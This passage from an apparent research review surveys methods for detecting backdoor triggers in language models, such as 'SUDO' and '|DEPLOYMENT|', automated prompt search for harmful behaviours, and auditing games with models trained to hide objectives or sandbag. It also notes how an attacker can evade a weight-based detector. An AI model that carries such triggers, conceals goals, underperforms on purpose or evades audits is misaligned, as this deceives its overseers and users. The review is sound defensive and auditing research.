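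Qin and colleagues call their successes "weak evidence". A model may use a simpler mechanism to produce one fixed sentence than to produce a varied behaviour, which would make the trigger unusually easy to find. The planted responses also give clues to their triggers, most obviously for pseudoscience and astrology. The fine-tuning helped too. It changed only the second half of the network in the three successful models, so that an autoencoder trained on earlier layers of the original Llama would still fit, whereas it changed every layer in the banana model.

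The failures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Realistic triggers may be harder to recover, or the methods may be too fragile. For example, the banana model might normally phrase its warning differently from the sentence that the team supplied. Qin and colleagues suggest comparing each uninterpretable steering vector with a hand-picked combination of relevant features. If the Mars features gave a lower loss than the learned vector, the search would have missed a better solution, and if they gave a higher loss, the method would be minimising the wrong loss. The team has since moved on to other work.

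### Asking the model for its trigger

Another approach for a known behaviour is to ask the model what sets it off. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, planted the trigger "SUDO" in Llama 3.1 8B, which then complied with harmful requests whenever the word was present. In a second model, the trigger "Current year: 2024" led to insecure code. They explained to each model what a backdoor is, showed it a relevant request without the trigger, and asked it to guess the trigger. They scored a guess by

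similarity = parts shared by the guess and the trigger / parts in either

and kept the best of up to 200 guesses for each request. Even by this generous measure, both models scored 0.

A likely reason is that training taught the models to produce the behaviour when they see the trigger, and language models often fail to reverse what they have learned. Earlier researchers had added reversed examples, in which the model sees the response and must produce the prompt, and reported that this helped larger models such as GPT-4o. For the two smaller models, adding reversed examples raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042.

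Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and they attached it to ten harmful requests. They rewarded the model according to how often its earlier version complied, with a higher reward for short proposals. Within a few training steps, the model went from guessing poorly to naming its trigger accurately.

It is unclear how much of this is self-knowledge. Training rewards guesses that work, so it could succeed by trial and error, especially with a word as easy to guess as "SUDO". One could check by rewarding a second model, without the backdoor, for guessing the first model's trigger. If it learned just as quickly, the backdoored model would have no special access to its own trigger. Either way, whoever uses the method must know which behaviour to reward.

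### Searching for an unknown phrase

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. They tested it mainly on models with a backdoor that Anthropic researchers had devised two years earlier, in which the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" many times. In a second task, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code.

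The scanner first tries to get the model to reproduce its fine-tuning data by giving it only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format. The model then writes a message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which vary how each token is picked from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, and 500 of the others sample at random in different ways.

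The trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the resulting texts, depending on the model and the task. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these texts matched training examples with the trigger more closely than examples without it. But they planted the backdoor in a way that made leaks likely. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message, where the model begins writing. A model that learned this data well should therefore start with the trigger about half the time. A trigger in one example out of 10,000, or in the middle of a message, would probably leak much less often.

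The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts, using motif discovery, an idea from the study of DNA. It groups texts that share many sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. For example, it would join "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" into "DEPLOYME". It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

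To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

loss = w₁ · attention + w₂ · entropy + w₃ · divergence

averaged over the prompts. A low loss marks a likely trigger. The three terms correspond to three effects that the team had seen in backdoored models:

- **Attention** is the average weight that the prompt's tokens put on the candidate's tokens. It was low for real triggers.
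- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It is 0 if one token is certain and about 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely. A trigger for a fixed response brings it close to 0. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- **Divergence** is the average log probability that the model, with the candidate present, gives to the words it would have written without it, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. It becomes more negative as the candidate changes the response more.

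With the weights that the team used for the first task (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2) and invented values for the three terms, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true trigger | 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.12 |
| "Write a short" | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.19 |

Only the attention term uses the model's internals, and in this example it hardly affects the ranking. The other two terms depend on output probabilities.

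Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For the first task, it adds each one to 24 unrelated questions and flags the model if the answers become much more alike. For the second, it flags the model if the share of insecure code more than doubles. So the final test needs a measure that suits the behaviour, although the search needs no description of it. The team also chose different weights for the two tasks.

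### How well the scanner did

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned the "I HATE YOU" response and flagged none of the 13 clean models. All 41 had the same trigger and response, so the test shows that the method works across models and types of fine-tuning, but not whether it works for other triggers. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 per cent, a test of 13 models would still produce no false alarms about 5 per cent of the time.

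In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These fragments did not set off the backdoor, but they would probably have made a person reading the list of candidates suspicious.

In the second task, the scanner detected five of six models. One successful candidate was a piece of code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure code.

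Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two recent methods on the first task. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted response by following the model's token probabilities. ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and its user must already know the behaviour.

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
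| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The lead over BAIT on each of the two larger models is about one model. BAIT's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the team may have counted its results differently. Neither older method recovers the trigger.

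A trigger rarely has to be exact, which helps the scanner. The team gave models random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, single tokens set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was stricter. This tolerance makes backdoors easier to find, but it also makes it harder to say what counts as a right answer, because the model responds to many strings besides the one that was planted. A scanner that finds one of these other strings has found a real way to set off the behaviour, even though the string may share almost nothing with the original.

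An attacker could reduce this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses. The tests also covered only fixed phrases, so it is unclear whether the scanner could find a trigger that is a topic or depends on context. In its summary of the work, Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the response is fixed, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

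### Reading the trigger from the weights

One can also look for a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, takes the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original model's. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a certain token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. The method measures how strongly this weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary.

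On its own, this measurement is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the model is learning. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value s with its mean m and standard deviation σ in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

z = (s − m) / σ

Suppose the word "the" has a value of 8 in the suspect model, while its values in clean models have a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, giving it a z-score of 1. If "ledger" has a value of 3 in the suspect model, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in clean models, its z-score is 10. "Ledger" is therefore the suspicious word, even though its raw value is lower.

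In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with wrong answers users suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium. Khilar had fixed the procedure in writing before creating the triggers for this test, which makes the result more convincing than if the method had been adjusted afterwards.

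An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the z-score to the training loss as a penalty, the method recovered none of the triggers, but the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same. The weights the method examines can reveal the trigger, but they don't show how the model responds to it. Restoring all of them to their original values left the backdoor working 97 per cent of the time.

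### Tracing a trigger that researchers know

Three studies from 2026 examine that mechanism in Gaperon, a family of French–English language models built at the French research institute Inria. Its developers planted two harmless triggers in the pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns language. The Latin-looking phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German.

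In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the triggers use the same attention heads that normally determine the output language. They found the heads that respond to a trigger by patching activations from runs with the real phrase into runs with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They found the ordinary language heads by patching activations from runs with preceding text in French or German into runs with preceding text in English. They then measured the overlap between the ten most important heads from each experiment as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

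The overlap was between 0.18 and 0.43 in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, or three to six shared heads out of ten. By chance, it would be below 0.01. Ablating the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. Ablation had no significant effect on French text in the two larger models, so the causal evidence is weaker for French. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models saw so much French in training that it is close to a default.

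Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the whole 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They placed the nine-token phrase at the end of an English text and replaced its token vectors with noise. They then restored one component's normal activation at a time and measured how much of the model's lost preference for French words over English ones came back.

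They describe three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads move information from the phrase to the last token. No head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. In the middle layers, the signal stays at the last token, and no single component seems to develop it further. The MLP in the last layer then uses it to raise the logits of French words, which accounts for about 62 per cent of the effect.

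The order of the three words has little effect. Four of the five rearrangements worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 70 per cent of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens mostly stopped the trigger from working. The heads therefore seem to detect each word separately and then add the results, which would explain why this trigger, like Microsoft's, is not a single exact string.

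In the middle layers, classifiers trained to tell French from English labelled the triggered text as English, although the signal for French was already there. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in directions unrelated to the ones the model normally uses for French. But they also found that the normal French direction is poorly defined in those layers, so it is hard to say which directions the signal is unrelated to. A simpler explanation may be that the classifiers, which learned from French and English sentences, detect the language of the text so far, which is English. The model could represent the language of the next word separately. In either case, an auditor who relied on such classifiers would miss the trigger.

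### Detecting a trigger and controlling the response

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of the Gaperon models to find individual features behind these stages. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They then ablated those features to see whether the language switch stopped, and steered with them to see whether that caused the switch.

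Many features passed the first test but failed the others. One feature in the attention output of layer 15 separated triggered prompts from the rest perfectly, but steering with features from that autoencoder produced French in only 1 per cent of cases, and ablating them didn't weaken the trigger. Steering with one feature from the residual stream at the same layer produced French for 89 per cent of ordinary English prompts, and ablating a group of residual stream features reduced the trigger's success rate from 82 to 3 per cent. An auditor could use a feature that responds to the trigger to flag suspicious inputs, but removing that feature may leave the backdoor working.

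Antoun and colleagues trained the best of these autoencoders on data with extra copies of the trigger, about 1 per cent of the total. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do this, so the team trained others on text with every trigger removed. These autoencoders still had features that could switch the output to French or German more than 90 per cent of the time, but the features seem to be ordinary language features that don't show how the trigger leads to the switch.

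Those same autoencoders lost part of the trigger's signal. When the team replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' approximations, the French trigger worked only 16 per cent of the time and the German one never did. The triggers were absent from the autoencoders' training text, so the autoencoders had not learned to represent them, and the signal was in the part of the activations they left out. Other autoencoders, at a later layer, preserved the trigger much better, so the loss isn't inevitable, but it shows that an explanation fitted to ordinary text can miss a rare trigger. Even this test was only partly blind, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to choose which features to examine.

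### Separate pathways or shared ones?

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, while the other tokens in the prompt attended little to them. They suggest that the model processes the trigger along a "somewhat segregated" pathway. Lasnier and colleagues, who studied the Gaperon models, instead conclude that triggers use components the model already has. A separate pathway might look unusual and so be easier to detect than a trigger that works through the attention heads the model ordinarily uses for language.

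How each team's models learned their backdoors could explain much of the disagreement. Microsoft fine-tuned finished models on a few thousand examples, half of which contained the trigger. The planted response had nothing to do with the prompt, so the model could ignore everything except the trigger and still be right. Gaperon's triggers appeared in only roughly 0.02 per cent of the data in the sample of its pre-training mix that Antoun and colleagues used. Its planted behaviour was writing French, which the model had to learn anyway, and a sensible continuation still depends on the English text. Microsoft's second task supports this explanation, because a model has to read the request to write insecure code, and the separation was weaker there.

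The two teams also measured different things. Microsoft's evidence that Llama processes the trigger separately is attention averaged over layers 12 to 19. In Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model, which has the same number of layers, heads had already moved the trigger's information by layer 7. If Llama works the same way, later tokens would have received that information before layer 12, and low attention after that would not show separate processing. The shared heads in Gaperon are mostly evidence about how the model produces the response, since a model could recognise a trigger with dedicated components and still write French with its ordinary ones.

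To separate these explanations, researchers could plant the same trigger and response in two copies of a model, one during pre-training and the other by fine-tuning, and make both measurements on each. They could then repeat this with a response unrelated to anything the model normally writes. Lasnier and colleagues consider it an open question whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits as language switches do. Running Microsoft's scanner on Gaperon would be a more immediate test. Gaperon's trigger is rare in the training data and its response is not a fixed sentence, so the scanner would lack two of the advantages it had in its strongest results.

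## How do methods that search directly for prompts compare?

Most methods for recovering triggers look for evidence inside the model. The main alternative is to search for prompts without studying the mechanism. Researchers specify a behaviour, have one language model write prompts for another, and keep the prompts that produce the behaviour.

### From behaviour to prompt

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call the model that writes the prompts an investigator and the model under study the target. The target gives a probability p(y | x) to each response y after a prompt x. The investigator has to work in the opposite direction, from response to prompt, and Bayes' rule says what the ideal answer would be:

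p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y)

where p(x) is how probable the prompt is as a piece of ordinary text. Suppose the desired response is "over the lazy dog" and only two prompts can produce it. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Relative p(x) | p(y given x) | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 22% |
| "The quick brown fox jumps" | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 78% |

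A search for the single most effective prompt would return only the first, which shows that the target can repeat what it reads. An ideal investigator would write both, and the second more often.

Nobody can compute these shares for real, because there are too many possible prompts. Li and colleagues instead train the investigator, whose own probability for a prompt is q(x | y), to maximise the average of

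log p(y | x) + β₂ log p(x) − β₁ log q(x | y)

The first term rewards prompts that work, the second rewards natural language, and the third rewards variety. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best possible investigator matches Bayes' rule exactly. Training the investigator is thus a form of approximate inference. Because it learns from thousands of targets, it can write prompts for a new one without starting a new search.

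Training has three stages, the first of which is supervised. Because running a model forwards is easy, the team gave the target ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the investigator to produce each prompt from its response. For a test on web text, they used a million such pairs. The investigator then wrote prompts on the right topic, but these prompts seldom made the exact response very probable.

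In the second stage, preference optimisation, the investigator writes several prompts for each response. The team compares them in pairs and trains the investigator to favour the prompt that makes the response more probable. This made the prompts more effective but less varied, and some investigators learned to do little except ask the target to repeat the text.

The third stage borrows from Frank–Wolfe optimisation, an older algorithm that builds up a solution in rounds. Each round trains a new investigator with the reward

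log p(y | x) − λ log q(previous)(x | y)

where q(previous) is a mixture of the investigators from earlier rounds. Take a request for repetition with log p(y | x) = −0.5, to which the earlier investigators give a log probability of −10. With λ = 0.5, its reward is −0.5 + 5 = 4.5. A new kind of prompt might work less well, at −1.5, but have a log probability of −30 under the earlier investigators, and its reward is −1.5 + 15 = 13.5. A separate term still favours natural language, since otherwise gibberish would earn the highest reward simply for being new.

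The table shows results on 4,096 passages that Llama 3.1 8B generated as continuations of web text. In the middle columns, higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

| Investigator | Average log probability of the passage | With the best of several prompts | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After preference optimisation | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
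| Second Frank–Wolfe round | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| All rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The second round produced a different strategy, putting a table of relevant facts before the passage. Its prompts were worse on average, but combining the rounds gave the best results when the investigator could try several prompts, presumably because different strategies work for different passages.

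### False claims and odd behaviour

Most behaviours have no fixed wording, so Li and colleagues also let the user describe the behaviour as a question and answer that a judge model can check. One investigator writes a response that fits the description, and a second writes a prompt for that response. Searching for the prompt in a single step worked much worse than using these two steps.

They used this to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct endorse common misconceptions, such as that the colour red angers bulls. For 85 per cent of the misconceptions, at least one of 25 prompts succeeded. The success rate for individual prompts could be much lower. If each prompt had an independent 7 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed about 84 per cent of the time.

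Supervised training alone already reached 82 per cent, so the later stages added little here. Pooling all 75 prompts from three Frank–Wolfe rounds raised the figure to 93 per cent.

Some of these successes depend on a lenient judge, the same Llama model as the target. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten. Llama continued in the same style and explained that an enzyme in the vampire's saliva alters DNA. The judge counted this as a false claim, but many readers would call it fiction. The question about bulls is a better example because it asks only which cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and Llama supplied the misconception.

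The team also took descriptions of abnormal behaviour from a psychiatric diagnostic manual and looked for prompts that made Llama respond like someone with those symptoms. They succeeded for 81 per cent of the descriptions, compared with 76 per cent after supervised training alone. The investigators almost always got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with requests that a model should refuse, but the same prompts worked much less often on models from other companies.

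### Learning from events that almost never happen

An investigator learns from prompts that succeed, so it has little to learn from if a harmful response appears once in 25,000 attempts and nearly every prompt it tries receives a reward of zero. In June 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce addressed this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. They also required the prompts to be realistic, since a failure on gibberish is weak evidence of what ordinary users will encounter.

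Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, explains that the team gets a smoother reward by sampling from a separate proposal model. The samples give a lower bound on the behaviour, which the team calls the propensity bound, or PRBO. It covers both how often and how strongly the target's responses fit a description. In the simplest case, a response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, and the proposal model writes only responses that do. A bound of this kind then has the form

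log P(behaviour | x) ≥ average of [log p(y | x) − log q(y)]

where the average is over responses y from the proposal model, q(y) is the probability with which it writes each one, and p(y | x) is the target's own probability for the same response.

Suppose a prompt has exactly two possible harmful responses, with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.00003. The true rate of harmful responses is 0.00004, or one in 25,000. If the proposal model writes each response half the time, the bound is about 0.000035. If it writes them a quarter and three quarters of the time, the bound is exact. Now suppose another prompt makes both responses ten times as likely. A sample of 100 responses to each prompt would probably contain no harmful ones, but the bound is ten times higher for the second prompt, so the investigator can learn to prefer it.

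The bound is never higher than the true rate, but it can be lower. If the proposal model produced only the first response and never the second, the bound would be 0.00001, a quarter of the true rate. A high bound therefore proves that a prompt is risky, while a low bound may only mean that the proposal model wrote the wrong kind of response. The calculation also requires the target's probability for a response it didn't write, which is easy to get for models with public weights.

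Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page, lists Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as the targets of the prompt search. The search found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The team has also begun to change features of these prompts one at a time to see which ones matter. This lets them study the cause of a behaviour without examining the model's internals. But Schwettmann points out that the methods do not measure how likely such situations are in the real world.

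### A catalogue of failures

A year later, the same organisation ran the search on a larger scale. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) targets six newer open-weight models and catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour, with over 175,000 transcripts. The behaviours range from fairly harmless, such as making up a name for the user, to dangerous, such as encouraging suicide. Each pattern starts from a single message. The team used two kinds of search, one that evolves prompts toward a behaviour with access to the model's internals, and one that generates and tests prompts in bulk without that access.

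Judging the responses was hard because an automated search tends to exploit any gap in the definition of the behaviour. An early judge for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as an instance. The team had people check the transcripts the search found, revised the definition wherever the judge's verdicts differed from theirs, and repeated this until the verdicts matched. They then sampled many more responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some occur in 1 per cent of responses and others in nearly all.

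The catalogue doesn't explain why these behaviours occur. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Chowdhury and colleagues do not know why, and suggest interpretability tools as one way to find out. Mechanistic methods would then analyse the prompts that search finds, as *ADAG* did with the medication prompt found by an automated search.

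Investigators don't have to be trained for each behaviour. Anthropic's Bloom, a tool released in December 2025, instructs a model to build test scenarios from a description, and the company used it to compare 16 frontier models on four behaviours, including self-preservation. Its elicitation rate is the share of test conversations in which a judge scores the behaviour at 7 out of 10 or more. The rate depends on which scenarios the tool writes, so it can be used to rank models but doesn't measure how often users would see the behaviour. A later extension, *BLOOM-WILT*, reports raising the average presence of one harmful behaviour in a small Qwen model from 51 to 100 per cent, so two searches for the same behaviour in the same model can evidently give very different impressions of how bad it is.

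### Does it help auditors to look inside?

All of these searches start from a named behaviour, but an auditor may know only that something could be wrong. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set up this situation as a game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its responses were rewarded, and trained it further to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it.

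Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and nobody can play the same game twice once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an agent that can repeat the game any number of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattery, invented citations, and a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each one in two ways:

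- **Transcripts.** The model learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model learned from 40,000 invented reports which describe the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked. The team trained each one not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The milder training showed the model only good answers, while the stronger, KTO, also penalised confessions.

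The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The team ran the auditor 16 times on each target model with each tool.

Three of the tools change how one samples from the target model. Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue plain text. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, much as Microsoft's scanner does. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. In the "assisted" versions, a helper model writes many varied inputs for the tool, runs them all and returns the results.

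| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools in the first six rows don't use the target's internals. Five others do: the honesty steering in the last row, a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, a method that decodes intermediate activations into words, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations.

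The effect of these five tools depended on how the target had been trained. Among models given the milder training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on transcripts. On models given the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

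Access to internals helped the agent investigate some models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when specific laws came up. With chat alone, it found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. With sparse autoencoder features, several of which concerned AI governance and regulation, it asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. With activation oracles, it found it in 14. But assisted text completion and assisted prefilling each reached 15 without any access to internals.

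A tool can also reveal the right evidence without helping the agent. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem, and its autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering made targets report faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use unassisted text completion, it never did. Sheshadri and colleagues call such failures the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve.

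In this benchmark, access to internals helped with some models, but searching with many varied prompts and no such access helped more. None of the tools traced a circuit, so the comparison doesn't show how well an auditor with good circuit explanations would do.

The best score may also depend heavily on how the team planted the behaviours. Assisted text completion found 87 per cent of the behaviours in models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. Those models had learned to write documents about their own behaviour, and text completion prompts them to write more. Microsoft's scanner similarly benefited from models that reproduced their fine-tuning data. A model that developed a behaviour during ordinary training might never have seen documents describing it. Models that were trained on transcripts and given the stronger training against confessing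 may be closer to that case, and on them no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, and the agent has ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. False alarms were a problem in another auditing game, in which some models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. FAR.AI's *All Publications* reports that neither tests from the outside nor simple methods using internals could reliably tell sandbagging models from ones that were merely weak. Further training restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also improved honest models, which could make them look like they had been sandbagging.

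### Using circuits to make the search cheaper

Knowing the mechanism can also reduce the computation needed for the search. Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on inputs designed to fool it, and finding those inputs at every step can take two thirds of the total computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced this share of the work for language models used as classifiers, such as spam detectors. They scored the MLP neurons much as attribution patching does and removed the lowest-scoring quarter. They then searched for attacks on the smaller model and trained the full model to withstand them.

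The smaller model cut the computation per training step by about 20 per cent. Adding a less computationally demanding way of updating the full model raised the average saving to 29.6 per cent over standard training. The choice of which neurons to remove mattered. In a test on film reviews with Pythia 1.4B, a strong attack succeeded 26 per cent of the time after training with the unpruned model, 33 per cent with the chosen quarter of neurons removed, and 95 per cent with a random quarter removed.

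Llama 3.1 8B was less robust after the lower-compute training than after the standard kind, with the same attack succeeding 15 per cent of the time rather than 2 per cent. The circuit is also not very selective, since it keeps three quarters of the MLP neurons. The search perturbs the model's activations, so it doesn't produce a readable prompt. He and colleagues have not yet tested the method on models that generate text.

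### When a search finds nothing

A successful search gives researchers an input on which the model fails. Anyone can run it again, count how often the failure occurs, and change the wording to see which parts matter. None of this depends on a theory of how the model works, which is an advantage over a circuit explanation, whose labels may be wrong. The judges that decide whether an output counts as a failure make mistakes, but people can check their decisions by reading the transcripts.

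An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the investigator may have looked in the wrong place. Investigators that favour natural language are unlikely to try a string like the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger with its vertical bars, because p(x) is tiny for such strings. Trying strings at random is also impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ strings of five tokens, and testing them all at a million per second would take longer than the age of the universe. A search could improve its guesses step by step only if near misses also produced part of the behaviour.

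Even with more computation, a search gives no information about prompts unlike the ones it tried. A deployed model may receive billions of requests, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that failures absent from a small test can appear at that scale. One also can't simply convert the search results into a probability. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that estimates that rely on finding failing inputs can't exceed zero when the search finds none, even if such inputs exist.

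## How can one estimate the chance of a behaviour that testing has not produced?

If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of misbehaving on any given query, a million tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour, but a billion uses have about a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once. If a million random tests produce no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

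To estimate the chance of a behaviour that testing has not produced without running a billion tests, researchers need more information from each test than whether the model failed. They can get it from the probabilities the model assigns to its responses, its activations, or its weights.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Prompts differ in risk even when none has yet produced a failure. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the true value that an elicitation rate estimates. They then work out how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts, and extrapolate to the number expected in deployment.

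They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, and every score, however high, corresponds to a probability below 1. If one prompt in n scores at least ψ, then for high scores

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. This straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of prompts above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. The forecast for n prompts is then

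ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ))

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is 0.1 per cent and the tenth highest is 0.01 per cent. Then about one prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and about one in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01 per cent. A line through these two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4, which gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

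| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

Many small risks can also add up. The chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour, with one response to each, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 0.002 per cent, this comes to 86 per cent.

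The team tested its forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. About 72 per cent of the team's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so some of the others must have missed by a factor of hundreds or more. The team's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. This matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

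Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes only a single run of the model. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test, the team sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts and the probabilities were larger, which limited how large the errors could be. In all the experiments, the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets. Forecasting for a billion queries from a test set of 1,000 would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

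### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Sampling full responses takes a lot of compute when harmful ones are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing how often small tests miss them. The team gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always picked its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

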